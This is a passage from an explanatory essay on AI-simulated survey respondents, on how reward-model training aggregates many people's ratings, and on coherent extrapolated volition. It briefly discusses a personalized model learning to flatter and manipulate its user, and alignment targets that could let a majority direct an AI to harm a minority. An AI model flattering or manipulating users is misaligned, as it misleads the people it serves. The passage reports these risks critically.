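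A more detailed prompt describes an individual. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave the model a real American's age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views, and told it to predict how that person would answer a question.

A *digital twin* simulates one person, using that person's past answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built theirs from a panel of more than 2,000 Americans. Each had answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took almost two and a half hours on average. They gave one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then asked it a new question.

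According to Chen and colleagues, product teams use simulated respondents to decide which features to build, marketers to test messages, and policy analysts to estimate how the public might react to a proposal. Some polling companies have adopted them too. YouGov (2026) promotes its digital twins as better than its competitors'.

### How closely twins match people

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people they were based on, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. On average, a twin's answer differed from its human's by about a quarter of the scale, which the researchers report as 75 percent accuracy. Random answers would have scored 63 percent. When the same people answered an earlier set of questions twice, their answers matched at 82 percent.

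The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy, since simulated people built from 14 demographic facts did about as well as full twins. The answers did help to distinguish people from one another. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation between twins and humans rose from 0.11 with demographic facts alone to 0.56 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 percent. But the average correlation across all outcomes was only 0.2.

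To learn what a group thinks, matching the group's average matters more than matching each individual. The twins' average missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would give a similarly good estimate. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so their errors would be spread unevenly across the population.

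Chen and colleagues compared simulated individuals with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On ten questions from the U.S. General Social Survey, the table was right 59 percent of the time, and the best of four models tied with it. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries, the table was right 39 percent of the time, and the models were right 17 to 25 percent of the time when they had to give a single answer.

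The Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce high-quality opinion polls. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, and that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

More detail can even make a simulation worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how people respond to marketing. Descriptions of only age and gender gave 62 percent accuracy, while detailed customer profiles written by experts gave 51 percent. As the researchers added traits, one model's internal representations of different people became more alike, and the average distance between them fell by almost 60 percent.

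### Flat groups and caricatures

Some critics of simulated respondents say that models flatten groups, and others say that models caricature them. These complaints seem to conflict.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of flattening. The researchers recruited 3,200 people and compared their written answers to nine questions with those of four models told to speak from the perspective of one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a member of Generation Z. They collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question, then sorted them onto five-point scales. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points, and human answers were more varied on nearly every measure. Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers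 became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues also found that models often *misportray* groups, meaning that they sound more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. They had some participants answer as themselves and others answer as if they belonged to a group they weren't in. One question asked what it is like to be a person with a given identity in America. Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The model was closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked to discuss immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

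One likely reason is that people rarely state their identity when they write online, so much of the text that mentions an identity comes from people outside the group. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of real members. The problem also depends on the task, since Wang and colleagues did not find it when people and models judged whether a message was offensive.

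Chen and colleagues found that language models caricature political groups by exaggerating how closely other attitudes follow political views. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the models' simulated answers. Across seven political categories, from the most liberal to the most conservative, the real share of people with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13 to 24 percent. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10 percent of the real variation and 60 to 69 percent of the simulated variation.

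To see how both complaints can be true, suppose that two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 100. Their average ratings are 48 and 52, and the standard deviation within each group is 20. The variance within each group is 20², or 400. Each group's average is 2 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between the groups is 2², or 4. The share of variance explained by group is therefore

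4 / (4 + 400) ≈ 1%.

Now suppose that a model gives the groups averages of 40 and 60, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. The variance between groups and the variance within them are both 10², so group membership explains 50 percent of the total variance.

| | Group averages | Spread within each group | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 48 and 52 | 20 | 1% |
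| Less variety within groups | 48 and 52 | 10 | 4% |
| Wider gap between groups | 40 and 60 | 20 | 20% |
| Both changes | 40 and 60 | 10 | 50% |
| No gap between groups | 50 and 50 | 10 | 0% |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, then among real people, a random member of the more favorable group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56 percent of the time. In the simulation with both changes, this rises to 92 percent.

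Wang and colleagues measured the spread within groups, while Chen and colleagues measured the share of the variation that group membership explains. Too little variety within groups makes that share larger, so this kind of flattening contributes to caricature. A simulation could get both groups' averages exactly right and still raise the share to 50 percent by shrinking the spread within each group to 2.

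"Flattening" can also mean that differences between groups disappear, as in the last row. This does conflict with caricature, and the evidence on it is mixed. Pew's simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to Smith (2026), in *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that a system called THESEUS pulled Democrats, Republicans and independents alike toward an even split. Its answers for each of these groups were off by 10 to 14 points, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in such results.)

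### The effect of how one asks

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose 60 percent of city dwellers and 40 percent of country people support a policy. A forecaster who knows only these figures and where each person lives must predict each person's answer. She will be right most often, 60 percent of the time, if she predicts yes for everyone in the city and no for everyone in the country. In her simulation, where people live explains all of the variation in support, but in reality it explains only 4 percent. If real support were 60 percent in the city and 55 percent in the country, she would predict yes for everyone, and the difference between city and country would disappear from her simulation.

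So even a perfectly informed forecaster who gives only best guesses will produce a caricature in one case and erase the difference in the other. Chen and colleagues asked for this kind of guess in their prompt, but that can't explain all of their results. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while one model's simulated people differed by 74. When real groups are that similar, the best guess for each will usually be the same, so the model was probably relying on a stereotype.

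A user asking a model about a group can request one answer for the whole group, separate answers from many simulated members, or a *distribution*, meaning the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared simulating voters separately with asking for the whole distribution, using profiles of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In a simulation of a past election, the separate simulated voters gave the largest party 88.0 percent of the vote, though it actually won 42.6 percent, as we would expect if that party was the best guess for nearly everyone. Asking for the whole distribution gave a much closer result, with only about 5 percent of the vote assigned to the wrong party. However, the election result was well known before the models' training ended, so they may have reproduced it from their training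 data.

On survey questions, asking for a distribution improved the match with real opinion in all three model families Özkan tested. But the simulated answers went from being about half as spread out as the real ones to being 26 to 37 percent too spread out. Chen and colleagues also found that asking for probabilities gave a much better picture of overall opinion. On the American questions, however, the models still gave people's actual answers slightly less probability than the lookup table did.

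It also matters whether a model speaks as a member of the group or describes the group from outside. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people and models abstract paintings and inkblots and collected the words these brought to mind. A classifier then tried to infer from the words which group they came from. With Republicans and Democrats, 50 percent would be chance:

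| | Own associations, or "You are a Republican/Democrat" | Predicting what the group would say |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 | 64% | 79% |

Real Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the pictures. People asked to predict each party's associations exaggerated the difference, and GPT-4o mini exaggerated it far more. The same model could produce two nearly identical groups when told to speak as a member of each party, or two caricatures when told to predict the parties' associations. Personality was an exception, because the classifier could often tell the models' introverts from their extroverts even when the models spoke as members. Further training on real participants' answers did not remove the stereotypes.

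*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, August 2026) reported an even flatter result. Robbani described a member of one group to Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, then replaced the whole description with one of a member of another group. The groups combined two traits, such as age and party, and the real answers came from Pew surveys. Swapping the descriptions changed the model's predictions by less than 2 percent of their total error, or 3.9 percent in a version trained to follow instructions. In one example, the survey answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the swap moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points.

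The formula behind the 2 percent measures how much closer the swap brings a prediction to the new group's real answers. A large change in the wrong direction would not count as movement, so the figure doesn't by itself rule out caricature. Robbani also read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters of the answer options, rather than having it write a reply. The studies thus differ in their models, their instructions and what they measured:

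| | Models and release years | Instruction | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama-based models, in 2023 versions | Speak as a member, in free text | Variety within a group | Too little |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (2024–2026) | Predict this person's answer | Share explained by group | Too much |
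| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 (2024) | Speak as a member, or predict the group's response | How clearly the words reveal the group | Usually weakly for members, strongly for predictions |
| Robbani | Mistral-7B (2023) | Answer after a description of the group | Improvement when the group changes | Almost none |

None of these are the strongest models available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But greater capability has not reliably helped so far. Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1. Özkan's simulated voters were concentrated on one party even though the models, Qwen3.6, GLM-5.2 and Gemma-4, were much newer than those Wang and colleagues tested. Possible causes include training models to predict likely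 text and training them on many people's pooled ratings, and making a model larger does not by itself remove either cause.

Simulated opinion often depends on an arbitrary choice of method, which a summary of a group shouldn't do. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine models estimate which of 300 airports travelers would choose to fly to. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Still, when Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in the prompt, about 10 percent of the two Claude models' predictions on the American questions changed.

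### What simulation is good for

Verasight found that THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, both among the most frequently polled questions in America. On newer or less prominent questions, the system was off by as much as 12.8 points. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that all the simulated people share.

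Elections are a fairer test when the result can't be in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 races, simulated data missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. This is a respectable result for a method that interviews nobody, although information about past elections and candidates may account for much of it.

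Simulation is easier to defend in pilot studies. A researcher could use it to find a confusing question or a missing answer option, then fix the questionnaire before giving it to real people. Wang and colleagues accept such uses, as well as some studies that would otherwise cost too much or expose participants to distressing material. They also found that giving the model random personal details, such as a pet's name or a favorite meal, usually produced more varied reactions than giving it a race or gender. When variety is the only aim, using these details also avoids the essentialist suggestion that identity determines opinion.

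Peng and colleagues give defenders another argument. To match the twins' modest correlation with people, a standard statistical model needed training data from about 180 participants who had answered the new question, whereas the twins needed none. The twins are therefore useful for guessing which people will score higher than others on something nobody has asked about yet, even if they estimate the average poorly.

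A more ambitious defense is to correct the simulation with human data. Suppose a pollster has 10,000 digital twins, and 58 percent of them support a rent cap. She interviews 500 of the people they simulate. Half of these people support the cap, compared with 56 percent of their twins. The twins' figure is 6 points too high, so she lowers the 58 percent to 52.

This removes the twins' shared error, but it saves interviews only if the twins' answers track differences between people well. If the twins' answers and people's answers have a correlation of *r*, this correction, with the best weighting, reduces the variance of the estimate by at most *r*². At the average correlation of 0.2, that is 4 percent, so 960 interviews could give as precise an estimate as 1,000. For the question about lack of control, where the correlation is 0.56, about 690 could be enough. The pollster can't know how high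 the correlation is for her question until she has interviewed some people.

Developers can also train a model further on real survey results. Robbani notes that this improves predictions for surveys like those in the training data but works less well on unfamiliar ones. Robbani also found that Mistral's internal representations of groups reflected their real differences in opinion better than its answers did, so there may be better ways to extract what a model has learned. So far, using other groups' real answers to the same question has given more accurate predictions than either approach.

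### What a single answer discards

Suppose a city council asks a model what young renters think of a rent cap, and the model replies that they support it. Even if most of them do, this answer leaves out a great deal:

- *Spread.* The reply could be the same whether 55 or 95 percent support the cap.
- *Minorities.* The opponents disappear, even if they are most of the young renters in one neighborhood, where the cap would have unusual effects.
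- *How views combine.* The council can't tell whether the people who want a cap are also the ones who want more building. If it asks about ten policies separately, the answers may add up to a program that no young renter supports, as happened with the five bills in Adam Schiff's district.
- *Intensity.* Supporters may barely care while opponents feel strongly, or the reverse.
- *Reasons.* Some renters may want a cap because they expect their own rent to rise, others because they think landlords treat tenants unfairly. Evidence about future rents would change only some of their minds. A model can write out plausible reasons, but these don't show why actual renters hold their views.
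- *Consent.* No young renter agreed to have the model speak for them, and none had the chance to object to the question.

Asking the model for a distribution can show how widely views vary and how large a minority is, if the percentages are accurate. Showing how views combine requires linked answers from simulated individuals, which current models get wrong most often. Ratings could capture how strongly people feel, and open-ended questions could capture their reasons, but the council would have to compare both with real renters' answers before relying on them.

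Better predictions still can't supply consent. Someone who gives a company 500 answers about themselves has not agreed with the answers their twin later produces. Real respondents can also refuse to answer, change their minds after hearing an argument, or tell the council that damp flats worry them more than rent. Wang and colleagues give an example of others speaking for a group. Relatives and carers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people's preferences for less stigma and better accommodations received less attention.

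## Reward models: training one AI on many people's ratings

When a language model answers on behalf of young renters, its reply depends partly on a stage of training that combined the opinions of many people, few of whom may rent. In this stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pay people to compare pairs of the model's answers, then train it to give more answers like the ones those people preferred.

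Raters can't judge every answer a model might give, so developers use the comparisons to train a second program, a *reward model*. It predicts how much people would like an answer, as a single number. Developers then train the language model using these scores instead of having people rate each answer.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

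1 / (1 + exp(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>)).

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula suits one person with settled tastes who sometimes chooses carelessly. Developers apply it to comparisons from many people, without giving the reward model data on who made which choice. In their literature survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this treats conflicting preferences as noise around a shared opinion.

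Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and two rank them as B, C, A. Each rater compares every pair. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. Only the gaps between the scores matter.

| | Raters who agree | Chance according to the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 60% | 42% |
| A is better than C | 60% | 78% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

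The fitted scores rank the answers B, A, C, although 60 percent of the raters prefer A to B and no rater ranks the answers in that order. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the person whose tastes would best explain the pooled comparisons. This user closely resembles the representative consumer.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*t* × score), where *t* is larger when the penalty is weaker, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model gave A, B and C equally often, then with *t* = 1 the trained model gives B 51 percent of the time and A 38 percent. With *t* = 10, the same small gap in scores leads the model to give B more than 95 percent of the time.

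### A voting rule that nobody chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled fit of this kind ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. In the example, B won 7 comparisons, A won 6 and C won 2, and these totals are also their Borda points.

This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. B has more actual wins than A, so it must also have more predicted wins, which requires a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the same equation in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

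The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each answer that can be set independently of the others. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. But the result shows that a step developers usually regard as statistical estimation is also an aggregation rule, and that a different technical choice would have produced a different rule. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. Fitting scores to those choices ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so A would win. If the raters instead gave each answer a number and the developers fitted scores to those numbers by least squares, each answer's score would be its mean rating.

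One argument for the Borda count here is that it picks B, the only answer that nobody ranks last. Its critics reply that it favors bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike. As with the school board's grant, the winner also depends on which other options are available. For example, if the model had written four nearly identical versions of A and the raters had no preference among them, each version would beat B by 13.5 points to 13. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so this can easily happen. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

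Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as the school board's members could. A paid rater who judges a few random pairs has little reason to do this, but people in an organized campaign might do it.

### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Users' comparisons of answers show which answer they prefer but not how much it matters to them, so training on these comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is a small convenience for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the money.

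Gölz and colleagues calculated how large such losses can be. They assume that each person gets between 0 and 1 unit of satisfaction from an answer, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, where a number β measures how reliably people choose the answer that satisfies them more. At β = 5, someone who gets 1 unit from one answer and nothing from another picks the better one 99 percent of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, they pick the better one 62 percent of the time.

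Suppose a fifth of the population gets 1 unit of satisfaction from answer A and none from any other answer. Everyone else gets 0.1 from every other answer and none from A. The average satisfaction is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for each of the others. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the people who benefit from it choose it nearly every time, and the rest, who only slightly prefer the other answers, often choose A by accident. With a small adjustment to the size of the groups, every comparison would split evenly, and no method could identify A as the answer with the highest average from one comparison per person.

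Gölz and colleagues call the worst possible ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and the average a method delivers its *distortion*. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. For the pooled fit, the guarantee is worse than this, but no worse than its square, about 6.4, provided that training is free to move the model to any answer.

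Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from the original, and this penalty can make the loss far larger. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a popular answer, C, that the original model almost never gives. The scores for A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C, and only slightly on the few direct comparisons between them. If the penalty keeps the model from switching to C, training must choose between A and B using scores that are a poor guide to which is better. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

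An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers such that a random answer from it is at least as likely to be preferred as a random answer from any other mix. This method achieves the lowest possible distortion, even with a limit on drifting. With the five raters, it would always give A. With the majority cycle over school aid, it would choose each option a third of the time. That might suit a chatbot that answers the same question often, but it would be a strange way to pass a law.

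All these figures are worst cases the researchers constructed, not measurements of a working chatbot. They also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same formula to users' votes on competing models. The top-ranked model may therefore be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### When a score reverses what everyone prefers

The Borda count at least satisfies the unanimity condition, but a reward model may not. It has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it can't set each answer's score independently. The simplest design, a *linear* reward model, scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. If the only feature is length, the score must either rise or fall with length, so a medium-length answer can never come first, even if everyone likes it best.

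Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the usual ways of fitting a linear reward model can produce one that ranks an answer above another, even when every rater prefers the second. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that best fit them overall can get a unanimous one wrong.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy found a way around this. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference. The scores must also respect every majority preference, unless there is a majority cycle, in which case the method drops some of them. Such corrections always exist, but they can't help with new answers, so the researchers developed a version that also penalizes mistakes made by the weights alone.

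They tested the weights on rankings by groups of five people, each of which had ranked four AI-written statements. The standard fit reversed 17.5 percent of the unanimous and majority preferences, and the new method reversed 1.4 percent. Among unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2 and 0.4 percent. They tested the weights on the same rankings they had used to fit them, so the results don't show how well the method would do on new statements.

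Most of the improvement is in following majority preferences, and whether that corrects an error depends on which aggregation rule one wants. A Borda count with no technical limitations would still rank B above A in the example, even though the majority prefers A. Requiring the scores to follow majorities replaces the Borda count with a rule that ignores how widely acceptable B is.

### Keeping more than one score

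People often find several answers acceptable, which a comparison can't record. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. The researchers recruited 20 Malaysians and, for each of 107 questions, had three of them judge whether each of three answers was acceptable. For 79 percent of the questions, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of them accepted.

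This is weaker evidence of deep cultural disagreement than it seems. The participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80 percent of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. But the result suggests that many comparisons require raters to pick a loser when they don't see one.

A reward model can keep some of this information by estimating a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Judging answers by the bottom of their estimated range instead reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell only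 from 68 to 66 percent.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single scoring function with a small set of weighted functions. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the total weight of the functions that score one higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the five raters, a perfectly calibrated set could consist of one function with weight 0.6 that ranks the answers A, B, C and another with weight 0.4 that ranks them B, C, A.

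Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general, but a good approximation needs few functions. The number required grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developers will tolerate. In practice, the researchers train one function at a time, using each new one to correct the remaining error.

They tested this on four datasets, using a language model with 8 billion parameters. One dataset used scores from other models instead of human ratings. On all four, sets of two to four functions had a lower error on new questions than any single ranking could achieve, and the gains leveled off at around six functions.

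The single ranking is easy to outperform. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a ranking must count the preference as either 100 or 0 percent, so its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16. The ordinary reward model in the example predicts 42 percent, for a squared error of about 0.03. But when developers train a chatbot heavily to maximize that model's scores, the chatbot behaves much as if everyone preferred B, so the comparison with a single ranking is still relevant.

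Developers could train a separate chatbot on each function and show users every chatbot's answer, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights. However, the functions may not correspond to real groups of people. If raters split evenly on every pair of three answers, half may rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, or half may rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Developers can't tell which population they have if the comparisons don't record who made them. The 2025 paper also warns that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer may be better than one that mirrors the population.

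### A model for each user

Personalization goes further by giving each user a model that fits their own preferences. Three of the five raters could get answer A and the other two answer B, so everyone would get their first choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) compares current training to making shoes in one size for everybody. A beginner and an expert need different explanations, and a compromise may suit neither. Personalized models did 15 to 30 percent better than unpersonalized ones on LaMP, a set of tests of personalized writing and prediction.

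The main worry about training a model on one user's ratings is flattery. If she gives higher ratings to answers that agree with her, the model will learn to agree with her. Training on many people's ratings can have the same fault if raters generally like agreement, but other people's ratings can count against an answer that pleases only her. A model that knows her well could also manipulate her more effectively, or make her current opinions so comfortable that she never reconsiders them.

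Gârbacea takes these risks seriously but argues that one model for everybody also shapes opinion, by making people more alike. In a study Gârbacea cites, people who relied heavily on language models wrote nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea proposes limiting what a model may adapt. Tone, length and technical level can follow the user's wishes, but factual accuracy and protection against harm to others must be the same for everyone. Topics that involve people's values fall in between and need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them.

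These limits are sensible, but setting them requires the kind of collective decision that personalization was supposed to avoid. Users who disagree about what counts as harm can't each have their own rule if the harm falls on someone else. Personalization also can't settle a question like rent control, because the city has to adopt one policy even if each renter's assistant gives her the answer she prefers.

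### Agreed standards instead of summed preferences

All these methods, including personalization, take people's preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences should not be the target. A rater who compares two answers for helpfulness is judging how well each meets a standard for assistants, so her choice is evidence about that standard, not a report of what she wants for herself.

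The distinction resembles the one Kornhauser and Sager draw between wanting something and judging something to be true, and it affects how to combine ratings. If raters share a standard and sometimes misapply it, pooling can cancel some of their mistakes, but not those that most of them make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of raters who fail to notice certain kinds of abuse directed at a minority. They suggest giving more weight to the people the abuse affects, who may also know more about its effects.

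The best-known argument for summing preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that an AI system and every person choose consistently under risk, in the sense of standard decision theory, and agree about how likely events are. If the system also satisfies the unanimity condition, the value it gives to any outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of the values people give it:

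U(x) = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions. People often can't rank two options that serve different values, such as a career and a friendship, and a person can be reasonable without ranking every option. The theorem also leaves open how to set the weights, which requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Even if someone solved these problems, calculating what would best satisfy everyone would be too complex to carry out, and no company or government has much reason to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially.

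They propose that each kind of AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Publicly written principles for AI are one way to state such standards. The college chatbot shows the advantage of this approach, since a good adviser tells students about money they may be entitled to even if most of them would rather read about something else.

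People may not agree on the standards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that agreeing on a few rules for a role should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, which seems right. They add that people who disagree can use different standards where a system barely affects outsiders. They also suggest that developers could follow the standards people *would* agree to where real agreement is missing. This last suggestion is the weakest, because somebody has to work out what people would agree to, and the people concerned may not accept the result.

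Negotiation also needs a procedure, and negotiators who vote still have to choose an aggregation rule. But they can choose it openly and revise it later, whereas the people who compared answers A, B and C never knew they were taking part in a Borda count. A standard for a role also has to settle fewer questions than a sum of everyone's preferences would. People who disagree about rent caps could still agree that an assistant should explain both sides' arguments accurately and leave the decision to the city.

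## Extrapolated volition and AI-written consensus: keeping only what members share

People who disagree about rent caps may still agree on how an AI assistant should discuss them. Such agreements make up a group's common core, the views that all or nearly all of its members share. Few members can complain that a summary containing only these views misrepresents them. But members often disagree about the questions the group has to decide, so the common core may contain nothing useful. One way to enlarge it is to ask what people would agree on if they knew more and had thought for longer. Another is to draft a statement, show it to the members and revise it until most of them accept it.

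### What people would want if they knew more

The AI safety theorist Yudkowsky (2004) took the first approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wanted a goal that programmers could give a superintelligent AI without imposing their own values on everyone else.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would predict what each of us would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also predict how we would change one another's minds as we matured together.

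The third condition concerns wishes that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill a neighbor and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once he hated less, the AI should leave the killing out of his volition. The AI would idealize each person by that person's own standards, unlike someone who describes the ideal Catholic, so it wouldn't need a shared account of the ideal human being.

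Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation unreliable. *Spread* is uncertainty about what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if they weren't offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down rather than guess.

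### What happens where wishes conflict

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes are *coherent*. Coherence rises with the number of people who share a wish and with how strong and settled it is, and falls as others oppose it. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 percent, so coherence requires neither a majority nor strict unanimity.

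Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. In that case, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's wishes diverge, it should leave options open.

These rules would give minorities considerable protection, but Yudkowsky partly withdrew them two days after writing them. He had come to see the AI as only a first procedure, used to find out which procedure humanity would want in its place. If replacing the first procedure required near-unanimity, the programmers' mistakes could become permanent, so he thought a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite everything without compromise.

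That makes conflict more dangerous. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80 percent of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to rule it out with a built-in list of rights, because programmers would have to choose the rights, and he expects that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. His safeguard is a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

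### How much say each person has

A basic objection is that there are many ways to turn billions of people into a single entity that "wants" something, and nothing about the people makes any one way correct. The online essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines several and finds that each gives somebody alarming power. For example, if the AI picks whatever beats every alternative in a majority vote, a 51 percent majority who agree about everything can have it torture the other 49 percent, even if the majority only mildly prefer this.

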